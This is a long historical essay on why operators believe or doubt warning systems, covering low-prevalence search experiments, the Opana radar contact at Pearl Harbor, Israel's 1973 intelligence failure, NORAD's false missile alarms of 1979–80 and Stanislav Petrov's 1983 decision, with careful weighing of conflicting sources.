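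No study, Tao's included, appears to have taught operators to doubt a warning system and then counted how many true warnings they rejected.

### Why searchers miss what they seldom see

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been trained to doubt. In a simulated baggage-screening task in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, and the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40 percent or more of targets when 10 percent or fewer of the images contain one.

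Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a test session, where half the cases were cancers. They missed a much smaller percentage of the cancers than radiologists had missed in the clinic, where cancers were rare. The images were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the difference, but the radiologists may have searched harder in a test than on an ordinary working day.

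The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing a delay before they answered. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold would. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, likewise analyse the problem as a shift in the threshold. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. Reminding a crew how terrible a miss would be may therefore only partly offset the effect of years without an attack.

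These experiments resemble the work of an analyst searching raw data more than that of a duty officer, who already has an alarm on the screen and only has to decide whether to believe it.

### The radar contact at Opana

Two army privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were running the Opana radar station at the northern tip of Oahu on 7 December 1941. Their shift ended at seven, but the truck taking them to breakfast had not arrived, so they kept the set on for practice. At 7:02 they detected something about 136 miles to the north. Lockard later told the Army Pearl Harbor Board that it was the largest echo he had ever seen, and that he first suspected a fault in the equipment (*Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard, Signal Corps, United States Army*).

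Elliott wanted to report it. According to the Joint Committee's *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr*, Lockard thought their work was over for the day but eventually agreed. Elliott estimated the delay at seven or eight minutes. Nobody answered the direct line to the information centre. The staff who plotted aircraft there had gone to breakfast. A switchboard operator answered the ordinary line and found the only officer present, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot.

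Lockard recalled giving Tyler the direction, distance and apparent size of the flight, and arguing "as far as we thought was reasonably safe". In the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army*, Tyler agreed that the operator had reported a large number of aircraft. Tyler thought for a moment and replied, "Well, don't worry about it."

Tyler believed the planes were friendly. On his way to work before four that morning, he had heard a radio station on the air and took this as a sign that B-17 bombers were flying in from the mainland. Such a flight was due. The planes could also have been the Navy's, since the Navy usually kept its movements secret. Tyler had been on duty at the centre only once before and told the commission he had very little idea what his job there was. Shortly before eight he heard noise, went outside and saw what he thought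 were Navy bombers practising over Pearl Harbor.

Tyler had sensible grounds for guessing that the planes were friendly, and little means of checking this himself. His mistake was to treat that guess as a reason to do nothing. Calling a superior would have done almost no harm if the planes were friendly, so he should have called even if an attack seemed very unlikely. But nobody had told him what to do with such a report, so much of the fault lies with the officers who set up the centre.

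Tyler estimated that he took the call at about 7:20, which left roughly as much time before the attack as an ICBM takes to arrive. Believing the warning might have reduced the losses, but it probably would not have stopped the raid because no fighters were standing ready. The attack killed more than 2,400 Americans, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*.

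### Israel in October 1973

Israel's defence plans relied on calling up reserves before a war began. Major-General Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, had assured the army that he would give enough notice for an orderly call-up. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, found no grounds for such an absolute promise.

Zeira's analysts believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had the air power to paralyse Israel's air force at its bases, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This theory, later known as "the conception", drew on good sources and seemed to have passed a test in May 1973. Reports predicted an Egyptian attack, and the defence minister and the chief of staff prepared for war. Zeira disagreed, and no attack came. But President Sadat had already decided to fight a more limited war under the cover of his air defences, for which he did not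 need that air power.

By early October the warnings included an unprecedented build-up on both fronts, a message from King Hussein of Jordan to Prime Minister Golda Meir, and the sudden departure of Soviet advisers' families from Syria. Military intelligence interpreted the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like those of earlier years. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, which draws on the commission's declassified records, reports that an intelligence officer was reprimanded after warning that Syria would attack. On 5 October the official assessment still put the probability of war at "low" or even "lower than low".

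The exercise explanation raised the threshold and also led the analysts to treat much of their evidence as uninformative. If an exercise would look exactly like preparations for an invasion, the sight of massed troops has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change anyone's estimate of the probability of war. But the size of the deployment should have counted in favour of war.

Israel's leaders may also have taken reassurance from a top-secret surveillance system that was switched off. *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013) describes a breakdown in communication among them over whether the system was operating. The historian Adam Raz argues that Zeira misled the chief of staff and the defence minister into thinking it was. If so, they took the absence of warnings from an inactive system as evidence of peace. This resembles an omission error, but better judgment alone would not have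 prevented it, because they had wrong information about whether the system was on.

At about 4:30 on the morning of 6 October, Zeira reported that war would begin at 18:00, but it began at about 14:00. Meir ordered full mobilisation but refused the chief of staff's proposal to strike first, because she feared losing American aid, according to the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*. She believed the warning but chose only the response whose consequences she could accept. Israel suffered over 2,000 dead and 7,000 wounded before it gained the upper hand.

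The commission mainly blamed intelligence officers, and Israelis still dispute whether politicians deserved more of the blame (Oren, 2022, *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*). The scholar Uri Bar-Joseph writes that Meir and other leaders had "ample warnings" from several sources and chose to disregard them (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly, 2014). But the politicians received their formal assessments from a single organisation, and to discount its view they would have had to overrule the only people whose job was to evaluate the reports.

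### Signals and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the best-known explanation of such failures in her 1962 book on Pearl Harbor. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes her conclusion that the United States had plenty of relevant information but also "a plethora of irrelevant" material. Signals that seem obvious afterwards were ambiguous at the time. Analysts paid more attention to signals that fitted their expectations, and no attack had followed earlier alerts in June, July and October. She concluded that plans had to work without certainty because nothing would provide it. The CIA's reviewer thought this too gloomy, because the United States had since built the unified intelligence system it lacked in 1941.

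The historian of codebreaking David Kahn rejected her account in a 1991 essay republished by HistoryNet, writing that "there were no true signals." Japan never transmitted a message that mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, and its requests for reports on American ships did not single out Hawaii. Between August and early December, 59 such intercepts concerned the Philippines and only 20 concerned Hawaii. In Kahn's view, better analysis could not have found the plan in the decoded messages.

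Kahn's argument is convincing about the intercepts, but it does not cover the radar echo, which was a true signal with a distance and a direction. Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, compares failures with successes and finds that precise, tactical intelligence matters more than imagination or better analysis. This fits Opana only in part, because the privates supplied that sort of intelligence to Tyler, who was not prepared to use it. Missile-warning sensors also produce precise data, so the danger for a modern crew is closer to Tyler's problem than to the codebreakers'.

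### What disbelief would cost a nuclear state

Believing a missile warning gives people a few minutes before the missiles arrive to move, shelter or fire whatever they would otherwise lose. The harm done by disbelief therefore depends heavily on what would survive without those minutes.

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958), a RAND strategist and Roberta's husband, argued that deterring an enemy required the ability to strike back after absorbing an attack. He was answering commentators who thought that a handful of hydrogen bombs would deter anyone. He calculated that even with ten bombers at ten separate, heavily protected sites, the chance of one surviving a huge missile attack was about one in a million.

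A state with only those ten bombers could lose its whole means of retaliation by disbelieving one true warning, while a state with submarines at sea would lose much less. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, *F* is 99 times *M* for the state with submarines. It would need to be 99 percent sure before launching, so it would not launch on a radar-confirmed warning that was 91 percent likely to be true. If *F* were only 9 times *M* for the state with bombers, it would need to be only 90 percent sure and would launch on the same evidence. About one in eleven such launches would start a nuclear war by mistake.

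Deterrence planners still have a serious case for believing warnings promptly. An enemy who expects hesitation has more reason to attempt a surprise attack, and can encourage that hesitation, as Egypt did by presenting its build-up as an exercise. Being ready to believe a warning may therefore prevent an attack, a benefit that a calculation about a single alarm leaves out. Weapons that survive an attack are also useless if nobody can order their use. Wohlstetter listed making and communicating the decision to retaliate as a separate obstacle that any deterrent had to overcome.

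This case is strongest for steps that leaders can reverse, such as sending crews to their bombers or moving people who could give orders. It is much weaker for a launch, because instead of believing alarms sooner, a state can protect its forces and command posts so that it loses less if it disbelieves a true alarm. However, Wohlstetter warned that dispersing weapons, moving them by road or keeping more armed bombers in the air could be expensive and increase the risk of accidents.

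## The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

American commanders took several reversible steps of this kind on three days in 1979 and 1980, when computers gave false warnings of incoming missiles. Declassified memos and a NORAD chronology record much of what the crews saw and did, though the accounts conflict on some important points.

### Alarms about real objects

Sensors can also give false warnings when the computers are working. At about four in the morning on 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon reported that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. William Odom, the White House military aide, found the resulting call chilling. In his memo to Brzezinski, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), he recalled hearing NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system". Strictly, the Pentagon's duty officer should have started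 a higher-level call with Brzezinski and the defense secretary, Harold Brown. He considered it, but no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

NORAD's phrase may have sounded more alarming than it was. A memo in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) lists "system confidence" separately from NORAD's own confidence. System confidence presumably means that the equipment is working, but a working radar can still track space junk. Odom mentioned that another radar had done so, with "high confidence", a few weeks earlier.

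Hart and Goldwater later attributed the Mount Hebo alarm to a decaying rocket body. But two days after the event, Odom had reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that further investigation made this explanation look less probable, and that the cause might never be known.

The other alarm of this kind came from a real launch. On the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, the Soviet Union fired submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands. Launches there were common, but the computed area where one missile might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The Strategic Air Command changed its readiness two minutes before the Threat Assessment Conference began, and the president's emergency command aircraft started rolling as the conference opened. Five minutes later, the duty officers established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.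 Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, thought the officers might have avoided the conference but had been prudent to call it. He counted two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater counted four.

### 9 November 1979

The November alarm looked much more like a war. NORAD's display showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, and the computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Brown described the sequence of events in an account for President Carter, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

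NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began alerting other commands. The Pentagon convened a Threat Assessment Conference. In less than a minute, officers there and at the Strategic Air Command, who received some sensor data directly, noticed signs that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's staff began to find inconsistencies after about a minute. The infrared satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars detected none of the submarine missiles on the display. The conference rejected the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm.

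By then ten fighters had been ordered to take off, and the emergency command aircraft took off without the president or the defense secretary on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on increased alert, but Wright states that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019) describes a full alert of both forces. Brown is more likely to be right. He wanted to reassure Carter, but he was writing a top-secret memo within two weeks of the event, and he admitted that the fighters and the command aircraft had launched. The later writers may have confused November with June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines.

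Sources also disagree about what NORAD concluded. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded that an "Attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also gives eight minutes, but reports that NORAD concluded *no* attack was under way. The identical timing suggests that both describe the same assessment and that someone left out a negative. Brown's account supports the Foundation's version, since the conference had already rejected the data. If NORAD had then concluded that an attack was under way, somebody should have called a Missile Attack Conference, but nobody did.

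Accounts differ on how quickly NORAD's staff became suspicious. According to the National Security Archive, they told Senator Hart in December that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. Brown's account is that they needed about a minute, which is less flattering to them and fits better with their decision to alert other commands.

The data came from a simulated attack used to test NORAD's computers. Press reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape, but investigators never found out how the simulation reached the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that four months of tests had not reproduced the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

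### Brzezinski's phone call

Gates's 1996 memoir contains the best-known story about these alarms. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then phoned back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States would have to retaliate. He did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour. He was a minute from calling the president when Odom phoned a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

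The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to 9 November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better because the alarm that day began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and screens showed 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles at various times. The later Archive headlines also quote Odom as saying of the June conference, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". Gates's explanation that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer applies to the November alarm.

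Even so, the June record does not fully fit the story. Odom's October memo indicates that the Pentagon brought him in when it convened a Threat Assessment Conference. The 3 June conference lasted eight minutes, which left little time for three phone calls, and NORAD had judged the data false before it began. Brzezinski probably did get a frightening call, but the details come second-hand from a book written many years later. If the call was in June, officials may have been telling the truth in November when they said nobody had notified top leaders.

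### 3 June 1980

This timeline combines Brown's memo to Carter, published as the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980); a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980); and the report by Hart and Goldwater.

| Minutes after first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | Its duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
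| About 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| About 4 | The screen clears; crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 6 | The same screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon convenes a Missile Display Conference |
| 15 | NORAD judges the data false |
| 24 | The Pentagon convenes a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
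| 29 | NORAD formally reports no confidence that an attack is under way |
| 32 | The Threat Assessment Conference ends |
| 33 | The Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post recognised the error within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and each post's display was different. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 ICBMs, all of which had already landed, although nothing had exploded.

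NORAD had difficulty settling whether the warnings were real because the false numbers never appeared on its own warning screen, which received data by another route. When the Strategic Air Command called about missiles, NORAD's crew could truthfully say that their screen showed none, but they could not see the caller's screen. The caller could reasonably wonder which of the two had failed. Checking the direct sensor feed could resolve this for submarine missiles, but for ICBMs the feed lacked data from the northern radars.

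The escalation after minute 15 is the oddest part of the record. Hart and Goldwater explain that the Pentagon's duty officer called the Threat Assessment Conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That is a generous reading, because NORAD had called the data false nine minutes earlier and such a conference automatically set aircraft moving. Pacific Command's aircraft took off because officers in Washington had convened the conference, regardless of what they said on it. The aircraft stayed up for several hours. The president's emergency aircraft also taxied into position but did not take off. Two minutes after Pacific Command's aircraft took off, Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles.

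Little of this was automation bias, since the crews had checked the screens against better evidence and drawn the right conclusion. But their checklists tied action to a display or a conference, so people kept taking precautions against an attack they no longer believed was happening. The delay in ending the conference would also have mattered in a real attack, because it finished 32 minutes after the first display, about two minutes longer than an ICBM takes to arrive.

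### The failed chip

An earlier sign of the problem had appeared on 28 May. For six seconds the Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles, and at nearly the same time 9,000 appeared on screen at the alternate command post in Maryland. Nobody alerted any forces, but NORAD began an investigation.

After the false alarm of 3 June, NORAD's engineers installed a software check to catch the error, then ran the system in the same configuration to try to reproduce it. They reproduced it on the afternoon of 6 June, but the check failed to stop the false data. The Strategic Air Command's displays showed 2,000 ICBMs. Within seconds, the Pentagon's showed 6 missiles and those at the post in Maryland showed 2,020. The Strategic Air Command again sent bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD reported that it had no confidence in the warning, and the Pentagon ended its Missile Display Conference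 after about four minutes, but the bomber crews' alert lasted 17 minutes. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House note that Odom wrote that day, confirms that officers did not escalate the incident to a threat conference, although congressional auditors later listed it as one.

Investigators traced the June alarms to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. To test the lines, this equipment continuously sent a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. This design allowed a single failing chip to turn the test message into a false attack warning by randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

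The diagnosis of a faulty chip is convincing but incomplete. A chip that put twos in place of zeros would explain the false counts of 200 and 2,020 missiles, but not the 9,000 reported on 28 May or the 6 reported on 6 June. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### How dangerous were they?

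Brown told Carter that the November alarm offered "considerable reassurance", because people had overridden the computer's mistake. By June he was more worried and called the situation "very serious". He still trusted the crews to prevent anything irreversible, but he wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms did not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. They thought the bomber alert was prudent, because crews would have only minutes to escape a real attack.

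In November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshal Shulman, the State Department adviser, disagreed in the same memo in which he complained about complacency (State Department, 1979). He asked whether Americans would not worry if they heard that a similar Soviet alert had sent up a dozen planes.

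The official account was also meant to help Washington persuade its allies to accept new nuclear missiles in Europe. In its cable *TNF* (1979), the State Department told American missions to stress how well the safeguards had worked. It attributed the fighter launches to an earlier alert, but the political scientist Scott Sagan found that there had been no such alert.

Sagan argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a misplaced tape for failures of organisation and design. He also thinks the outcome might have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. The Kuril launches came less than three months before the chip failed, so a false alarm during missile tests was plausible. Crews would then have seen false missiles on their screens while their sensors detected real ones. However, the crews rejected the June data even though the Soviet invasion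 of Afghanistan had already damaged relations.

Hart and Goldwater are right that these events stopped many steps short of a launch. Brown's confidence in the remedies seems less justified. In November he told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. But on 5 March 1980 the system treated a simulated target as real, and the next day a wrongly set switch in Australia let test data through as a live warning. The crews caught both errors immediately, but they had the help of a general supervising each test and, for the second, 72 hours' notice from NORAD. On 9 November they had no notice, the false attack looked the same at every command post, and only the sensor data showed that it was false.

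### What changed

NORAD moved software testing to a separate $16 million centre in Colorado Springs, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditing office, the GAO. The GAO was blunter than the senators, writing that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Engineers replaced the line-test message with one that contained no missile counts, and added checks on outgoing data. NORAD's crew also got a screen showing what the other command posts were receiving, and its commander had to release every outgoing warning. A permanently open voice line let the posts compare displays immediately.

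Under its new rule, the Strategic Air Command would alert the bombers only after NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the system, or after direct sensor data supported the warning. This made another needless alert less likely, but a crew waiting for confirmation could lose some of the few minutes it had to get airborne. The delay was probably short for submarine-launched missiles, which the direct sensor data covered.

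The new checks did not end the false reports. GAO's 1985 review, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, found that NORAD had dealt with the faults behind the earlier alarms, but that "the false events have not stopped". NORAD's computers still processed data differently from those of the other commands, so officers comparing their screens could not assume that every difference meant a fault.

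## Why Stanislav Petrov and other operators doubted their warning systems

In June 1980 American crews could reject the attack shown on their screens because their sensors had detected nothing. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet crew had a harder problem because a satellite had detected something real, probably sunlight reflected off clouds, and the software classified it as American missiles. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He became known in the West as the man who saved the world, though specialists disagree about how close the world came to war.

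### What the computer reported and what the crew checked

The Oko satellite system monitored American missile fields for the heat of a launch. The Soviet military accepted it for service in December 1982, and Podvig counts seven working satellites by September 1983. A computer at Serpukhov-15, a secret base south of Moscow, processed the satellites' data and determined whether a heat source was a missile. Operators there could also view the images from the satellites' sensors.

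Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a screen lit up with the word "launch". Over the next few minutes the computer reported four more missiles, and the message changed to "missile strike". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

The computer sent the alarm automatically to the command post of the early-warning army, one level up. Podvig thinks it also reached the General Staff. According to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsourced list on the GlobalSecurity website, it stopped at the command post. In both versions, Petrov's superiors had received the alarm before he gave his opinion, which contradicts the popular story that he kept it from them. Kimball, for example, writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to Moscow. But Petrov told a Danish journalist that when he rang the command post, the officer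 there replied, "I can see it; take it easy; do your job" (Libak's *Nuclear War*, 2004).

Petrov's job was to judge whether the alarm was real. In a 2004 interview quoted by The Register (2013), he said he had written the procedure himself and that the crew followed it, checking all the systems. Some results were more useful than others.

| Check | Result | What it could tell him |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and software | No fault found | Little, since equipment in working order can still mistake sunlight for a missile |
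| Satellite picture | No trail of flame | A lot, if the light was good enough for one to show |
| Ground radars | No missiles | Almost nothing so soon after a launch |

Petrov later gave the radars as one reason for his decision, because he trusted them more than the satellites. But Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) estimate in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. Missiles from Montana would therefore have stayed out of the radars' view for about 15 minutes, and Petrov had eight to ten minutes to decide, so he should have expected empty radar screens whether or not the attack was real.

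The satellite picture gave Petrov a better reason to doubt the warning. He had watched many American test launches, and each had appeared on the monitors as a bright funnel that grew longer before disappearing behind the curve of the Earth. This time he saw no funnel. Chatham House, a London policy institute, blames poor weather for the lack of visual confirmation. If that is right, the crew might not have seen a real launch either.

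Chatham House writes that other Oko satellites gave the same warning as the first, Cosmos 1382. This is hard to reconcile with the cause that Forden and colleagues propose, which required one satellite to be in exactly the wrong place. Cosmos 1382 was about 32,000 kilometres up, and a line from it to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have continued to the sun. High clouds near the base could have reflected sunlight to the satellite, with each new reflection looking like another launch. The official commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult light. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle.

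Petrov rang the command post again and reported a false alarm, though he doubted his own judgment. "I was only 50/50," he told the Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). His superiors heard a definite verdict with no sign of that doubt, whereas American crews could have reported medium confidence.

### Petrov's reasons

Petrov explained his decision in interviews up to three decades later, and his emphasis changed. In 2004 he stressed the missing flame trail, and in 2015 he stressed the radars. No one can now establish which consideration was decisive that night.

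Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the warning was that it showed only five missiles. His superiors had often told him that an American attack would be massive, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which relies mainly on a history by the journalist David Hoffman. His reasoning was sound for a planned first strike, because five missiles would have left most Soviet forces able to retaliate. It would not have exposed the false alarm of November 1979, when NORAD's screens showed a plausible number of missiles. It could also have misled him if the five had been the start of a larger attack, or if someone had launched them without authority.

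He also saw no political reason for a surprise attack. "I gave the Americans the benefit of the doubt," he told Libak. He thought they were militant but not suicidal, and they had no defence against Soviet retaliation. Another officer could easily have concluded the opposite. Petrov's training had taught him that the Americans might well attack, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the Soviet leadership feared a surprise attack that year.

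Finally, Petrov knew that Oko was unreliable. The military had put it into service before it was fully ready. He was deputy head of the department responsible for its combat algorithms and, according to Chatham House, had been debugging the main computer for several weeks. Even the alert's strength made him suspicious. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure that one could have passed them all in those conditions.

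The number of missiles and the missing flame trail were evidence about this particular alarm. In terms of signal detection theory, they improved Petrov's ability to tell a real attack from a false alarm. His distrust of Oko raised the amount of evidence he needed to believe any alarm. Podvig lists the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems among the factors that reduced the danger of war by mistake. He is probably right, but the same distrust would have made a real attack easier to dismiss.

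Petrov's figure of 50/50 probably describes how uncertain he felt, since it is difficult to defend as a calculation. By Bayes' rule, and assuming Oko would detect any real attack, its alarm had a 50 percent chance of being correct only if an attack was as likely that night as a serious false alarm. The small number of missiles and the missing flame trail should then have lowered that chance further. For a new system with known faults, 50 percent looks much too high.

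### What commanders could reproduce

Some of what helped Petrov could help other crews. A command can show its operators the sensor image as well as the software's output, and teach them what a real launch looks like in the image and when the sensor is likely to fail. Before the alarm, Petrov had noticed that the line between day and night ran across the United States just as Cosmos 1382 came into position, and the sudden change of light might have caused the satellite to give a false reading. A duty officer without his background could learn to watch for this condition, or the software could flag it.

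Petrov was standing in for a colleague that night. *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from Imbrie and Buchanan's book on AI and war, calls it "sheer luck" that he was making the decisions. But Russia Matters reports that he regularly worked 12-hour shifts at the centre to keep up with the system. Although he was on duty that night by chance, a software specialist was taking shifts at the console at all because of a sensible staffing practice that other commands could copy.

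Petrov was lucky that the system reported so few missiles. If Forden and colleagues are right, the number depended on how many clouds reflected sunlight, and fifty reflections would have removed one of his main reasons for doubt. He was also lucky that the error did not produce a convincing flame trail in the image.

Petrov gave much of the credit to his education. Thirty years after the event, he told the BBC that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He believed that anyone else on shift would have raised the alarm. He had been less certain in 2004, when he told Libak that "it is difficult to know if others would have acted differently." Imbrie and Buchanan rely on the later, more confident account.

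### Other Soviet false alarms

Professional soldiers sometimes doubted their instructions. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles, an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed. The rest recognised the order as a mistake, according to a book by Valery Yarynich that Podvig cites.

This episode is the best evidence against Petrov's belief that his colleagues would simply have followed the computer. The evidence is limited, though, because the centres may have consulted one another, and the order may have looked wrong in a way that a missile alarm would not. It is also unclear how many centres would have ignored a genuine order that arrived unexpectedly.

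On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in eastern Russia ran the combat computer in training mode while demonstrating the system to a senior party official. He had not told his superiors, and the computer reported a missile attack from China to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed.

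In March 1979 the system processed a calibration track of an American missile as a real attack. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* attributes this to a crew who were testing a reserve computer and switched it to combat mode without confirmation that the calibration track had been disconnected. The leadership did not begin the launch procedure in response to either alarm.

Both cases resemble NORAD's mistake of November 1979, when simulated data reached a live display. The cases show that Soviet officers other than Petrov could identify a false alarm, but not how they did it. The officers may have reasoned as Petrov did, or someone may have telephoned the radar site.

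The same list describes an alarm in July 1978 that corrected itself. A radar detected a real Chinese missile test, and the program reported an attack on the Soviet Union. To save computer memory, programmers had stored a boundary that did not match the actual border. After 25 seconds the program moved the predicted impact point back to China. An officer could have recognized the false alarm simply by waiting half a minute.

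In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket apparently set off an alarm at a Russian radar. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to his commanders. *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014) reports that a top general who had been on duty later gave a different account. According to the general, officers called off the alarm before anyone contacted Yeltsin, who then re-enacted the event to look tough during the war in Chechnya.

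Podvig also doubts Yeltsin's story, noting that no disinterested source with knowledge of the event has confirmed it. But Podvig's evidence that someone demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the following day is a message from Blair, so his version of the re-enactment is not independent of Blair's.

### How close the 1983 alarm came to war

Petrov averted a nuclear war only if everyone above him would have believed the alarm had he confirmed it, and the Soviet leaders would then have launched on satellite data alone. Podvig doubts both. The early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff could each have rejected the alarm. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly often, and operators knew that the system was unreliable. Even if the leaders had believed this one, they would at most have sent the preliminary command and waited for nuclear explosions.

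The memoirs and interviews behind Podvig's account support his description of the procedure fairly well. He also writes that there is no evidence the General Staff was considering acting on the warning, but this is less reassuring because almost no documents exist in which such evidence could appear.

Others think the leaders might have ignored their own procedure. *Skepticism*, a page on a website set up in Petrov's honour, argues that the satellite warning alone could have triggered a war. It quotes Blair's view that the Soviet system was "on hair-trigger alert" and expected an attack. His main example is the shooting down of the Korean airliner. This is evidence that frightened people might have misread a warning, but it does not show that the leaders would have launched nuclear missiles after one.

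Blair also contradicts Podvig on policy, writing that the Soviet Union copied the American practice of launch on warning, but the policy he describes was based on satellites and radars. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on the country's nuclear forces, likewise told the Associated Press that the leaders would have waited for the radars to confirm an attack. Since there were no missiles, the radars would have found none. The dispute over Soviet launch policy therefore matters less to this alarm, unless the leaders would have acted before the radars could check.

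Podvig's argument that the higher command centres would have recognised the error is weaker than his argument about the launch procedure. For the first 15 minutes, those centres may have had little information beyond the computer's alarm and Petrov's report. Confirmation from an officer who knew the software so well would have been persuasive, and three more layers of officers would have added little protection if they all relied on the same data. A wrong report might have led to the preliminary command, which would have left Soviet forces able to carry out a launch order. Petrov made that command less likely, but he probably did not prevent a nuclear war.

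### Rank, punishment and knowledge

Petrov was well placed to overrule the computer because he commanded the shift, had written its procedure and knew the software. A junior operator with the same doubts would have had to persuade someone else, as the privates at Opana had to in 1941. Chatham House warns of conformity bias, the tendency of people in a hierarchy to follow their superiors without question.

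Petrov's crew did not provide much of a check on him. When the siren sounded, they looked to him in confusion, and he thought they were close to panic. A second officer could help if they examined the satellite picture separately and recorded an opinion before hearing the commander's. Two people looking at the same automated verdict may do no better than one, as happened with the paired students in the flight simulator.

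Confirming the alarm might have been safer for Petrov's career, since an officer can blame the computer for a false warning he passes on but must answer alone for rejecting a true one. According to the BBC, his decision breached instructions to rely on the computer readouts. Forden and colleagues, however, describe his centre's task as validating the satellites' warnings, which would make rejecting a false one part of his job. Officers need to know before an alarm sounds whether their duty is to rely on the computer or to check it.

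Petrov's treatment after the alarm gave other officers little encouragement to follow his example. A senior commander praised him the next morning and promised to recommend him for a medal, but the investigators reprimanded him for failing to keep the log. He could hardly have written in it during the alarm, when he was holding an intercom in one hand and a telephone in the other. Petrov believed the investigators were looking for scapegoats, and that rewarding him would have meant blaming the system's designers. The Sun Journal (2004) reports that he received no further promotion, though he denied that his superiors had persecuted him and said he had continued to command shifts.

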